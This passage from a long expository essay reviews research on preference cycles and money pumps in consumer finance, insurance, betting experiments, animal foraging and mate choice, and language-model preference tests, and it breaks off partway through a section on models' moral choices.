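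The effort of finding the fees explained some of this. But an earlier version of *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* reports that when the researchers displayed the fees clearly, over 80% of participants still didn't put all their money in the cheapest fund. Participants gave a lot of weight to each fund's average return since launch, which differed because the funds had started on different dates. People with more financial knowledge paid lower fees, and those who chose expensive funds sensed that they were making a mistake.

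The expensive fund is close to a dominated choice, since the cheap one would almost certainly leave the investor with more money. The loss recurs because the fund deducts its fee every year, although the investor may have made only one decision. An investor with a preference cycle would, for example, pay to move from the cheap fund to the expensive one and then pay again to move back. A mistaken belief that past returns predict future ones explains the choices without any cycle.

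Health insurance in the United States provides clearer examples. A plan's deductible is the amount that patients must pay towards their own treatment each year before the insurer contributes. Consider two plans that cover everything above the deductible:

| | Annual premium | Deductible | Total cost if healthy | Total cost if seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-deductible plan | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
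| High-deductible plan | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $2,200 |

Some employers offer a low-deductible health plan that is financially dominated by a high-deductible one, so anyone who picks it loses between $300 and $800, however ill they become. Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees at a large American firm and reported in 2017 that most had chosen dominated plans. The excess spending was equivalent to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Liu and Sydnor estimated in *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans* that the high-deductible plan dominated the low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms offering both.

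Bhargava (2015) describes experiments on why people choose these plans. Long menus were part of the problem, but most participants still chose a dominated plan when they had just four options that differed only in price and deductible. Most also couldn't work out basic differences in what the plans were worth. They seemed to choose a deductible that suited their view of their own health and their tolerance for risk, without comparing total costs. This is a poor way to choose insurance, but someone who always follows it can have transitive preferences.

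### Bets judged one at a time

The closest match to a money pump among these losses comes from narrow bracketing, which means judging each decision on its own when several decisions together determine the result. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, tested it by asking people to make two choices from the same sheet of paper:

- Choice 1: (A) gain £2.40 for certain, or (B) take a 25% chance of gaining £10.
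- Choice 2: (C) lose £7.50 for certain, or (D) take a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people find A and D attractive because they like to play safe with gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. The instructions stated that both choices would count. Adding up the results shows that A and D are the wrong pair:

| Combination | Result 25% of the time | Result 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
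| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

B and C are equivalent to A and D plus a free 10p. Nobody who likes money should prefer A and D, whatever their attitude to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker ran four versions of the experiment in London, mostly with students:

| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate choices, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Two separate choices, imaginary money | 44 | 34% |
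| Two separate choices, imaginary money, 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations, real money | 45 | 0% |

In a survey of the American public using imaginary sums of up to $1,000, 66% of people chose A and D, the dominated pair, when the choices were presented separately, but 6% did when they were shown the combinations. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem in 1981, had found that 60% chose the dominated pair when small amounts of real money were at stake.

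Narrow bracketing did not explain every mistake. On another pair of choices in the survey, 29% of people picked the dominated combination even when they could see all four combinations, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. But they fitted a statistical model to the survey and estimated that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of their decisions. People who answered three maths problems correctly were not significantly less likely to choose a dominated combination.

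The trick works on almost anyone who judges bets separately. A person's risk premium is the amount of average winnings they would give up to avoid a gamble. B is worth £2.50 on average, so a person who takes £2.40 instead has a risk premium of at least 10p. D is the same gamble as B with £10 subtracted from both results. It is worth −£7.50 on average, so a person who prefers it to a certain loss of £7.50 has a risk premium of zero or less. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that if adding or subtracting a fixed sum changes the risk premium of someone who judges bets separately by more than some amount, a pair of choices exists that makes that person throw away that amount. Using the preferences they estimated from the survey, they calculated that a typical person could be led to give up at least $183 in a single pair.

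Only people whose risk premium never changes in this way are safe, and economists generally agree that this doesn't best describe real attitudes to risk. Even someone who maximises expected utility within each choice is vulnerable unless their utility function has one special shape. A person can therefore lose 10p without having a preference cycle. Even if they rank every gain, loss and gamble consistently, they can lose because they apply that ranking to each bet separately and forget to add up the results.

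With a suitable customer, a trader could turn this into a profit. Suppose someone owns gamble B and owes a bill of £7.50. The trader buys B for £2.40, then offers to pay the bill if the customer will accept gamble D in its place. If the same draw settles both gambles, the trader pays £9.90 in total and collects £10 whatever the result, either as B's prize or as D's loss, leaving the customer 10p worse off. This is a weak money pump in the first section's terms, because the trader can't repeat it until the customer has another gamble and another bill.

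Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants lost the 10p to an experimenter who had designed the choices for that purpose. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not investigate whether such situations arise naturally, or whether firms would want to create them and could do so.

### When competition protects customers

Laibson and Yariv's theorem that competitive markets contain no Dutch books is one reason why firms might not profit from inconsistent customers. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everybody at the same price. But if the person believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake could be very expensive.

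Laibson also works through a money pump based on impatience. A customer he calls Naif has 3 units of goods to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Her satisfaction on day 1 is

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts for each day. She cares half as much about each later day as about today, and on day 1 she treats days 2 and 3 alike. Once day 2 arrives, however, it becomes "today", and she cares twice as much about it as about day 3. She doesn't see this change coming.

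| | Goods for days 1, 2 and 3 with one arbitrageur | With competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The lone arbitrageur first helps her even out what she has on days 2 and 3, then helps her undo most of that, and keeps some of her goods each time. She accepts both offers because each seems at least as good as what she has. She ends up with less on every day, and the arbitrageur has taken about a third of a unit from her original six. When arbitrageurs compete, they undercut one another until she can exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another, so when she changes her mind she returns to where she started and loses nothing. If she had foreseen that she would change her mind, even the lone arbitrageur could not have exploited her.

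Competition might similarly help an agent with cyclic preferences, although Naif's preferences change over time and are never cyclic at any one moment. Take the agent from the first section who will pay $1 for each swap around A, B and C. A rival could offer the same swaps for 90 cents, and another for 80, until the fee barely covered the cost of making the swap. If swaps cost nothing to make, the agent could keep swapping for free. If each costs 40 cents, no seller makes a profit, so competition may remove the incentive to look for cyclic customers, but the agent still loses $1.20 every three swaps.

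The theorem also applies only to customers whose preferences are separable over time, which means roughly that what they consume on one day doesn't affect how much they want on another. Selden and Wei (2015) point out in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that this must be true both before and after a customer's preferences change. Addiction is an obvious exception, since a smoker's craving today depends on how much they have smoked before, so the theorem does not rule out Dutch books against smokers.

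Even customers who fit the assumptions can be harmed. If Laibson's customer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trading in a competitive market again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units, so nobody has pumped her. But she is worse off by her own standards on each of the three days, whether or not she foresees her change of mind. On day 1, for example, her satisfaction falls from about 1.47 to 1.45.

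### Fees that customers overlook

Even in competitive markets, firms can profit from what customers fail to notice. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 but would use about $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended rate of printing. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they knew the ink cost per page when they bought the printer.

Xavier Gabaix and Laibson explained in 2006 why a rival might not gain by revealing such costs. Imagine that a bank account costs $100 a year to provide. Half the customers are naive and pay $80 a year in unexpected fees, while the other half avoid the fees by taking precautions that require $20 worth of effort. Competition pushes the annual charge down to $60, because the average customer brings in another $40 in fees. Naive customers therefore pay $140 in total, and careful ones pay $60 plus the $20 in effort. Now an honest bank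 opens, charges everyone $100 with no hidden fees, and explains to naive customers how the other bank works. Customers who understand the explanation will do better to stay at the old bank and avoid its fees, at a total cost of $80, so the honest bank gains no business.

In experiments on eBay, sellers made money from this kind of inattention. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions with different shipping charges. According to Laibson, auctions with free shipping brought in $7.54, and those with a $3.99 charge brought in $10.14 including the charge. Bidders had reduced their bids by only $1.39 to allow for the charge. In a later experiment with 76 iPod auctions, each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page.

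Adding more sellers may not help much either. In a model that Laibson describes, customers misjudge the value of identical products by random amounts, and each buys whichever seems best. If these errors follow a bell curve, increasing the number of sellers from ten to a million reduces the profit margin by only about two-thirds. Clearer information would reduce the margin further, so firms have little reason to provide it.

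Customers can lose money in these ways without having cyclic preferences. The eBay bidders could all have had transitive preferences over the total price, and a bidder who read the shipping charge would have had no inconsistency to exploit.

### Markets that exploit customers without limit

Some economists have found conditions under which markets give customers no protection. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) describes people who decide whether to buy a lottery by asking one earlier buyer how it went, and who buy if the answer is good. If a product earns 60% of buyers $5 and costs the other 40% $20, buyers lose $5 on average, yet six in ten newcomers will hear a good report and buy it. The paper shows that a market can exploit such people over time through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. These buyers are mistaken about the asset, whereas Naif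 is mistaken about her own future behaviour.

*Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) reaches an even more extreme conclusion. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, holds that people judge results as gains or losses, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and become less sensitive to each additional dollar as the sums grow. It also holds that people distort probabilities, but firms can extract unbounded profits even from consumers who don't.

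Suppose someone values a gain of *x* dollars at √*x* and a loss of *x* dollars at −2√*x*. A firm offers them a bet that will probably win them $1 but carries a small chance of a large loss. The person will accept as long as the chance of losing is no higher than this:

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable chance | Customer's average loss per bet |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 21 | $3.81 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 201 | $49 |
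| $1,000,000 | 1 in 2,001 | $499 |

A loss 100 times as large feels only ten times as bad, so the firm can increase its average profit indefinitely by making the loss larger and rarer. Azevedo and Gottlieb prove that this is possible for nearly all versions of prospect theory that researchers use. They also prove that for any bet, there is another that both the firm and the customer prefer. Standard models of competition therefore have no stable outcome in which firms stop offering bigger bets. Laibson and Yariv's theorem rules out trades that leave a customer with strictly less, but it doesn't rule out these bets, because a customer who accepts one usually wins.

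*Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* shows that distorted probabilities can have the same effect. Under common assumptions about the distortion, a seller can design a bet that looks attractive to the buyer but has an average loss as large as the seller likes.

In practice, customers can't lose more than they have. *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* (Hinnosaar, 2016) extends the theory to auctions in which the winner pays either nothing or a huge sum, depending on the second-highest bid. Hinnosaar notes that bidders' budgets would limit the seller's profit. With only $10,000, the customer in the table could lose at most $49 a bet on average. Hinnosaar knows of no seller who runs such auctions, but warns that this doesn't mean the auctions would be unprofitable. The paper also cites a result by Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack that people with these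 preferences may keep gambling until they have nothing left. They could end up as poor as the victim of a money pump without having cyclic preferences.

A firm that wants to take money from inconsistent customers has easier options than looking for preference cycles. It can charge thousands of customers a hidden fee without knowing anything about them individually, and a fund can attract investors the same way by advertising its past returns. To exploit a preference cycle, the firm has to find a particular person who has one. It could recover the cost of the search only if it faced little competition and the same customer kept returning, or if many customers shared the cycle.

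## Preference cycles in bees, birds and other animals

Biologists who look for preference cycles in animals mostly want to know how animals make choices, and have shown little interest in exploiting the cycles. Many foraging models assume that each food has a fixed value to an animal, based on how much it helps the animal survive and reproduce. An animal that chose by these values would have transitive preferences, apart from mistakes, but one that compared its options feature by feature, as Tversky's students did with his gambles, might not.

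### Jays, bees and worms

In 1997, the biologist Thomas Waite tested 12 wild gray jays in a park in Ontario. Gray jays hide food for the winter and can make hundreds of trips a day to do it. Waite set up two wire-mesh tubes, each closed at one end, with raisins inside. A jay could see into both from a perch but had to hop into one to get the food, and going further in presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options:

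| Choice | Average | Range across the 12 birds |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin at 28 cm over two at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins at 42 cm over three at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin at 28 cm over three at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

All 12 jays mostly chose one raisin over two, and two over three. If they had a fixed ranking, they should have clearly preferred one raisin to three, but none did. Five chose the three raisins more often than the one, which completes a cycle. The evidence for this last preference is weak, however, because it was statistically significant in only three of the five birds, and in none remained significant after Waite corrected for having tested 12 birds.

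One jay's choices are hard to explain as a transitive ranking that changed from visit to visit. It took two raisins over three every time, and one over two 78% of the time, so it should have taken one over three at least 78% of the time, but it did so only 48% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues were also sceptical of animal studies, but this bird looks like a better candidate for real intransitivity than most.

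The jays' choices could come from a simple rule of taking the nearer food unless the other tube holds a lot more. A jay following this rule wouldn't reach farther for one extra raisin but might for two.

Some honeybees also showed intransitive preferences when Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, had them choose between artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how deep it was. Another 12 bees could have made their choices by either giving each flower a fixed value or comparing the flowers with each other, so their choices don't help to decide between the two explanations.

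The clearest cycle comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes worms choosing between pairs of smells. Many of the sets of smells that violated transitivity contained the same three chemicals, and the researchers adjusted the doses until they had a reliable cycle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers also ruled out that the cycle came from combining the choices of worms with different transitive rankings.

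The researchers traced the cycle to single sensory neurons, in which one smell can alter the response to another without an equal effect in the other direction. A worm can therefore have cyclic preferences without following a rule like the jays'. But the researchers had searched for a set of smells that would produce a cycle, as Butler and Pogrebna did with gambles, so the result is weak evidence of how often worms' preferences cycle in the soil.

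### Adding a third option

Several well-known studies of irrational choice in animals found that an animal's choice between two options changed when a third was added, rather than finding preference cycles. Such a change can violate regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Bateson and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment by Hurly and Oseen in which rufous hummingbirds fed from artificial flowers, some with more variable amounts of nectar than others. The birds avoided the more variable kind when there were two kinds of flower, but preferred the kind with intermediate variability when there were three. All four birds that faced both situations chose the intermediate flower more often when there were three kinds, but four birds is a very small sample.

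*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith, 2002) reports that adding an unattractive third option could change the preferences of both species. The addition tended to increase preference for whichever of the original two options it resembled more. In 2015, Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan reported a similar effect in female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. Adding a third, less attractive call reversed the females' preference between the other two.

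These effects vary with the species and the choice. A decoy call did not sway frog-eating bats, but fruit-eating bats changed their preferences among fruits. Hummingbirds' preferences depend on the alternatives when flowers differ in nectar volume or concentration, but not when the flowers differ in length.

An exploiter could in theory use a reversal like the frogs' as a money pump, even if the agent's preferences form no cycle while the set of options stays the same. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when only those two are on offer, but B to A when C is also there. The exploiter displays C and charges the agent to swap A for B, then hides C and charges it to swap B for A. The agent ends up with A again but less money, and the exploiter can repeat the process. This would require a full reversal, whereas many of these experiments found only that an option became somewhat more popular.

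### Animals with consistent rankings

Some other animals rank their options consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice between females from different inbred strains. They counted how many sets of three strains produced a preference cycle and compared that count with the number expected from random preferences. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) reports that the male flies' preferences among ten strains formed a complete ranking. If coin flips had decided all 45 pairs, the chance of a complete ranking would have been about one in ten million.

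These were the combined preferences of many males, and a group can have a transitive ranking even when some of its members don't. Arbuthnott and colleagues analysed males of each genetic background separately, so this is less of a concern than it would be with people.

Individual fish have given a similar but weaker result. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* describes 40 females that saw three males, two at a time. The researchers assumed that a female preferred the male she spent more time in front of. Of the 40 females, 36 had transitive preferences, compared with the 30 that random choice would produce on average. The four with cycles were no less decisive than the others. But each female saw each pair only once, so these cycles could be mistakes, and some of the 36 may have been transitive by chance.

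Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, tested starlings for both cycles and third-option effects and found no overall violation of transitivity or regularity. Slime moulds, which have no brain or nervous system, illustrate why the two should be distinguished. The 2023 worm study lists them among the organisms with transitive preferences, yet in 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that adding an option could change a slime mould's choice between two others.

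Unlike most studies, the 2023 study varied how much of each food the worms could get, so their choices could be tested against GARP, the standard economists apply to grocery shoppers. The worms chose as if they were maximising utility, although the same species had cyclic preferences among three smells. Whether an animal's preferences are transitive therefore depends on what it is choosing between, and there may be no useful answer to whether worms in general have transitive preferences.

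### Hunger between tests

Some apparent cycles arise because the animal's state changes between choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences would form a cycle only if she held them all at once, which she never does. A restaurant could charge her for all three without exploiting her, because she would get a dinner she wanted.

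Experimenters can create this problem without noticing. They can tell a person what each option is, but an animal has to learn by trying it, and different options may leave it hungrier or fuller. Imagine a bird that prefers big, slow meals when it is hungry and small, quick ones when it isn't:

| Test | State of the bird | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium meal | Well fed | Small |
| Medium or large meal | Well fed | Medium |
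| Small or large meal | Hungry | Large |

The bird appears to have a cycle, although it had a transitive ranking at every moment.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested whether hunger could explain why adding a third option changes starlings' choices. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. The researchers first left out the third option and varied only how much extra food the birds received. The starlings preferred the larger, slower reward more strongly when they had eaten less.

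The researchers then trained two groups of six starlings with a third option, which supplied a lot of food in one treatment and less in the other. The first group tended to prefer the larger reward more strongly in the treatment with less food, which left them hungrier, though the difference fell just short of significance. Their preference also grew faster over a session in that treatment, as expected if hunger was the cause. The researchers gave the second group extra food to make up the shortfall, and the difference between the treatments disappeared.

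With only six birds in a group, failing to find a difference is fairly weak evidence that there was none. The first experiment is stronger because it shows that hunger alone can shift the preference. Hunger could therefore plausibly explain other third-option effects in experiments that didn't control how much the animals ate. Schuck-Paim and colleagues didn't test whether hunger explains cycles.

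It probably doesn't explain Waite's overall result. His jays carried the raisins away to store them, and he varied the order of the three tests so that each pair came first, second and third equally often. But a jay's hoard grew as the tests went on, and Waite and colleagues later found that jays with bigger hoards became more willing to face danger for food. A single bird's cycle might therefore be due to the order of its tests.

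Being full can cause cycles for another reason. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) describes a monkey called Ada that chose between pairs of foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread, and showed several cycles when she was full. She saw each pair only twice, and a full monkey may hardly care which food it gets, so these cycles could easily be noise.

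### When a cycle is the best way to survive

An animal's best choice can also depend on what it will be able to do later. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that this can make cyclic choices the best way to stay alive. In their model, an animal has to survive the winter. It burns one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 units, and starves if it runs out. In each period it forages in one of the places available, where it finds either two units of food or nothing. Arkes and colleagues give these figures for three places:

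| Place | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills it | Average change in reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

Suppose only two of the places are available all winter. If the animal has between 15 and 38 units of energy, its best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C.

The preference for C over B makes sense, since C has more food and is no more dangerous. It is harder to explain why the animal would risk the predators in B to get away from A, but not the same predators in C, where there is more food.

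This is because C is a much better place to recover from bad luck. An animal with 15 units that goes to B and stays there has about a 5% chance of starving before it fills its reserves. In C, the chance is about 1 in 14 million. So if C is available, the animal can safely stay in A until its reserves fall below 15, then go to C. If its only fallback is B, it has to leave A as soon as its reserves fall to 38. Houston and colleagues describe the unused option as insurance.

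The cycle disappears at either extreme. An animal with 39 or 40 units should prefer A to C and C to B, because it is far from starving. One with fewer than 15 should prefer C to B and B to A, because it needs food urgently.

The animal loses nothing by choosing like this, since any other choices would lower its chance of surviving. The pattern is also hard to exploit. When the animal picks A over C, it is choosing A now with C to fall back on, but C isn't available when it picks B over A. These are different situations, much as staying at home was a different option for Maurice when the alternative was the Alps. If the animal had to commit itself to one place for a long winter, it would prefer C to B and B to A. Someone who sold it the right to forage in one place and took away its right to forage in another would face this ordinary ranking, which contains no cycle.

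Suppose the animal was naive enough to swap around the cycle anyway, losing one unit of energy each time. If it started with 20 units and ate nothing, it would have 14 after six swaps, and at that level its preferences are transitive. The pump would stop until the animal had rebuilt its reserves.

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, uses the model to answer the money pump argument. Following the philosopher Samir Okasha, he holds that we should judge the whole strategy instead of each choice in isolation. This is a good defence of the animal's rationality, but the strategy relies on C staying open, so someone could still kill the animal by closing C just as its reserves fell to 15. The animal would die because it wrongly expected C to stay open, a mistake that an animal with no cycle could also make.

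Cyclic choices can be best even when the animal's state doesn't matter. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes later work by McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Houston in which the options take different amounts of time. It compares a foraging animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. To see how a cycle can arise, suppose the developer has three months left to work, and that each month there is a 50% chance that somebody else buys a house still on the market. A quick house takes one month and earns £8,000, a medium one takes two months and earns £10,000, and a slow one takes three months and earns £9,000. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

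| Houses on the market | Expected profit from starting with the first | Expected profit from starting with the second | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and medium | £8,000 + 50% of £10,000 = £13,000 | £10,000 + 25% of £8,000 = £12,000 | Quick |
| Medium and slow | £10,000 | £9,000 | Medium |
| Slow and quick | £9,000 | £8,000 | Slow |

The developer chooses quick over medium, medium over slow, and slow over quick. Only when the choice is between quick and medium is there time to do both houses, so it makes sense to do the quick one first and hope the medium one is still there. Swapping the developer's quick house for a medium one is a different choice, because the other person keeps the quick house and the developer has only one. If the developer can have only one house, medium is better than slow and slow is better than quick.

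These models show that cyclic choices aren't necessarily mistakes, but they don't show that real animals cycle for these reasons. Waite used a related model to find conditions in which natural selection could favour choices like those of his jays, but he didn't claim that the jays faced those conditions.

### Who could pump an animal

An animal in the wild has no money and rarely trades, so an exploiter would have to take food, energy or time from it. In the experiments above that found cycles, animals made a series of choices, but no experimenter led an animal around its cycle and took something from it at each step. Like Tversky's experiments on people, these experiments also didn't measure how much a swap was worth to the subject, so we can't calculate how much an animal could have lost.

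In such an experiment with the worms, a researcher could let a worm crawl to a drop of diacetyl, then put isoamyl alcohol nearby, then trimethylthiazole, and then diacetyl again. If the worm followed its preferences each time, it would return to the smell it started with and use energy on the way. But it might get used to the smells and stop responding, and the researcher would gain nothing from the energy it had used.

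Capuchin monkeys would be easier to trade with because they can learn to use tokens as money. In 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos published experiments in which capuchins exchanged tokens for food and bought more of a food when its price fell. The monkeys also preferred one of two sellers who gave the same amount of apple on average. The preferred seller showed them one piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed them two and sometimes took one away. The preferred seller could exploit this by adding the second piece slightly less often. The monkeys would then get less apple for each token, but this would exploit their reaction to how the food was presented and wouldn't require a preference cycle.

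Deceptive flowers are among the most familiar exploiters in nature. Many orchids have no nectar but look or smell like something a bee wants. The bee wastes time and energy on a visit, while the orchid may get its pollen carried to another flower. A bee that visits several such orchids loses repeatedly, but this happens because it mistakes them for something better rather than because its preferences form a cycle, and it can learn to avoid them.

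A plant could profit from a cycle only if the bee moved between at least three kinds of flower and gave up something at each move. The plants that benefited would also have to be the ones that kept the cycle going, but a bee can leave for a competing plant.

Animals can lose food repeatedly even when nobody is exploiting them. Zentall describes pigeons that chose between two options. On 20% of trials, the first option gave a signal that food was coming, and on the other 80% it gave a signal that no food was coming. The second gave a signal that was followed by food half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the first, which earned them about 20 meals in 100 trials instead of 50. They may have liked having a signal that meant food was certain. There were only two options, so a preference cycle did not cause the loss.

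Natural selection acts on the losses animals actually suffer. A preference like the pigeons' could do great harm in the wild if they often faced that choice, and selection would then tend to remove it. A preference cycle that nobody exploits does an animal little or no harm, so it could persist for as long as the shortcut behind it remains useful.

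## Preference cycles in language models

Language models are in some ways easier to test for preference cycles than starlings. They don't get hungry between questions, they can answer hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers can put each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. It is less clear whether a model's answers express preferences the way a person's choices do, but a cycle in those answers could still cost money if someone gave the model money to spend.

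### Forced choices and a utility scale

Most studies ask a model to choose between two short descriptions of the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to pick the one it preferred from each pair and reply only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since many models favour a particular position. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%, so the model appears indifferent between them.

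They then looked for a utility scale that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.3 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time. No scale can reproduce a cycle, because each outcome would need a higher average than the next all the way round. A poor fit is therefore a sign that the model has no consistent ranking.

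Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. Those that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fewer preference cycles, and their preferences fitted a utility scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each preference were decided by a coin flip. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility.

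The more capable models also gave more decisive answers, which may explain part of the decline in cycles. An agent with a transitive ranking gives cyclic answers in only about 1% of rounds if it errs one time in a hundred, but far more often if it errs one time in five.

The outcomes also made cycles unlikely. They ranged from receiving a ceramic mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Tversky had warned that an arbitrary set of options will rarely reveal a cycle. But Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about outcomes with similar estimated utilities, which makes the test somewhat harder.

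### Better versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) searched more deliberately for inconsistencies. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a ladder of seven outcomes from worst to best. They kept the 100 ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, reliably put in the right order. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question ten times with the two options in each order.

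Between two versions on the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, which is unsurprising because the ladders had already passed a similar test with GPT-5.5. But a consistent model should also pick a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is something else. The seven percentages rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 combinations of model and settings.

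Ajayi and colleagues treat a failure as intransitivity, but not every failure is a cycle in the model's majority choices. Suppose a model always picks version 5 over version 4:

| How often version 4 beats the alternative | How often version 5 beats the alternative | Result of the test | Cycle in majority choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Pass | No |
| 90% | 80% | Fail | No |
| 60% | 40% | Fail | Yes |

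In the last row, the model prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to the alternative, and the alternative to version 5. In the middle row, it prefers both versions to the alternative, so its majority choices are transitive, but some rounds must contain a cycle. It picks version 4 over the alternative in 90% of rounds and the alternative over version 5 in 20%, so it must do both in at least 10%. Each of those rounds is a cycle, because it always picks version 5 over version 4. A mixture of transitive rankings, like that of Jim's adviser, could not produce these percentages.

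The test is strict because a model fails if there is one small dip anywhere on the ladder. If the six steps were independent, a model that got 92% of them right would pass only about 60% of the time. A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements. For example, if it picks the alternative every time, its line is level at zero, which counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its percentages barely changed on average from the worst version to the best, so it may have passed some tests by ignoring the improvements.

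Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning, which lets a model work through a question in writing before it answers:

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

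Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, made little difference to two others, and made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Model size did not predict consistency well. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one might make its values more coherent, but they did not test this.

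The largest gap was between GLM-4.5 before and after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version passed 10.1% of the time and the finished one 79.5%. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the earlier version from its probabilities instead of counting its answers. Probabilities can show a dip from 50.2% to 50.1% that a count of 20 answers would usually miss. The earlier version's percentages were very close to a steady trend, closer than those of all but one other entry in the study.

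Consistency also depended on the subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species but 38% on outcomes about personal freedom. Reasoning raised the first figure to 89% and left the second almost unchanged at 39%, though these categories had only four and three ladders, respectively.

### Moral choices

Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing, and these principles form 21 pairs. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in two orders, so each model faced 12 sets of 21 choices. They read the probability of each reply directly from the model instead of estimating it from a limited number of answers.

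| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the more likely choice in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking matches every choice with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 |

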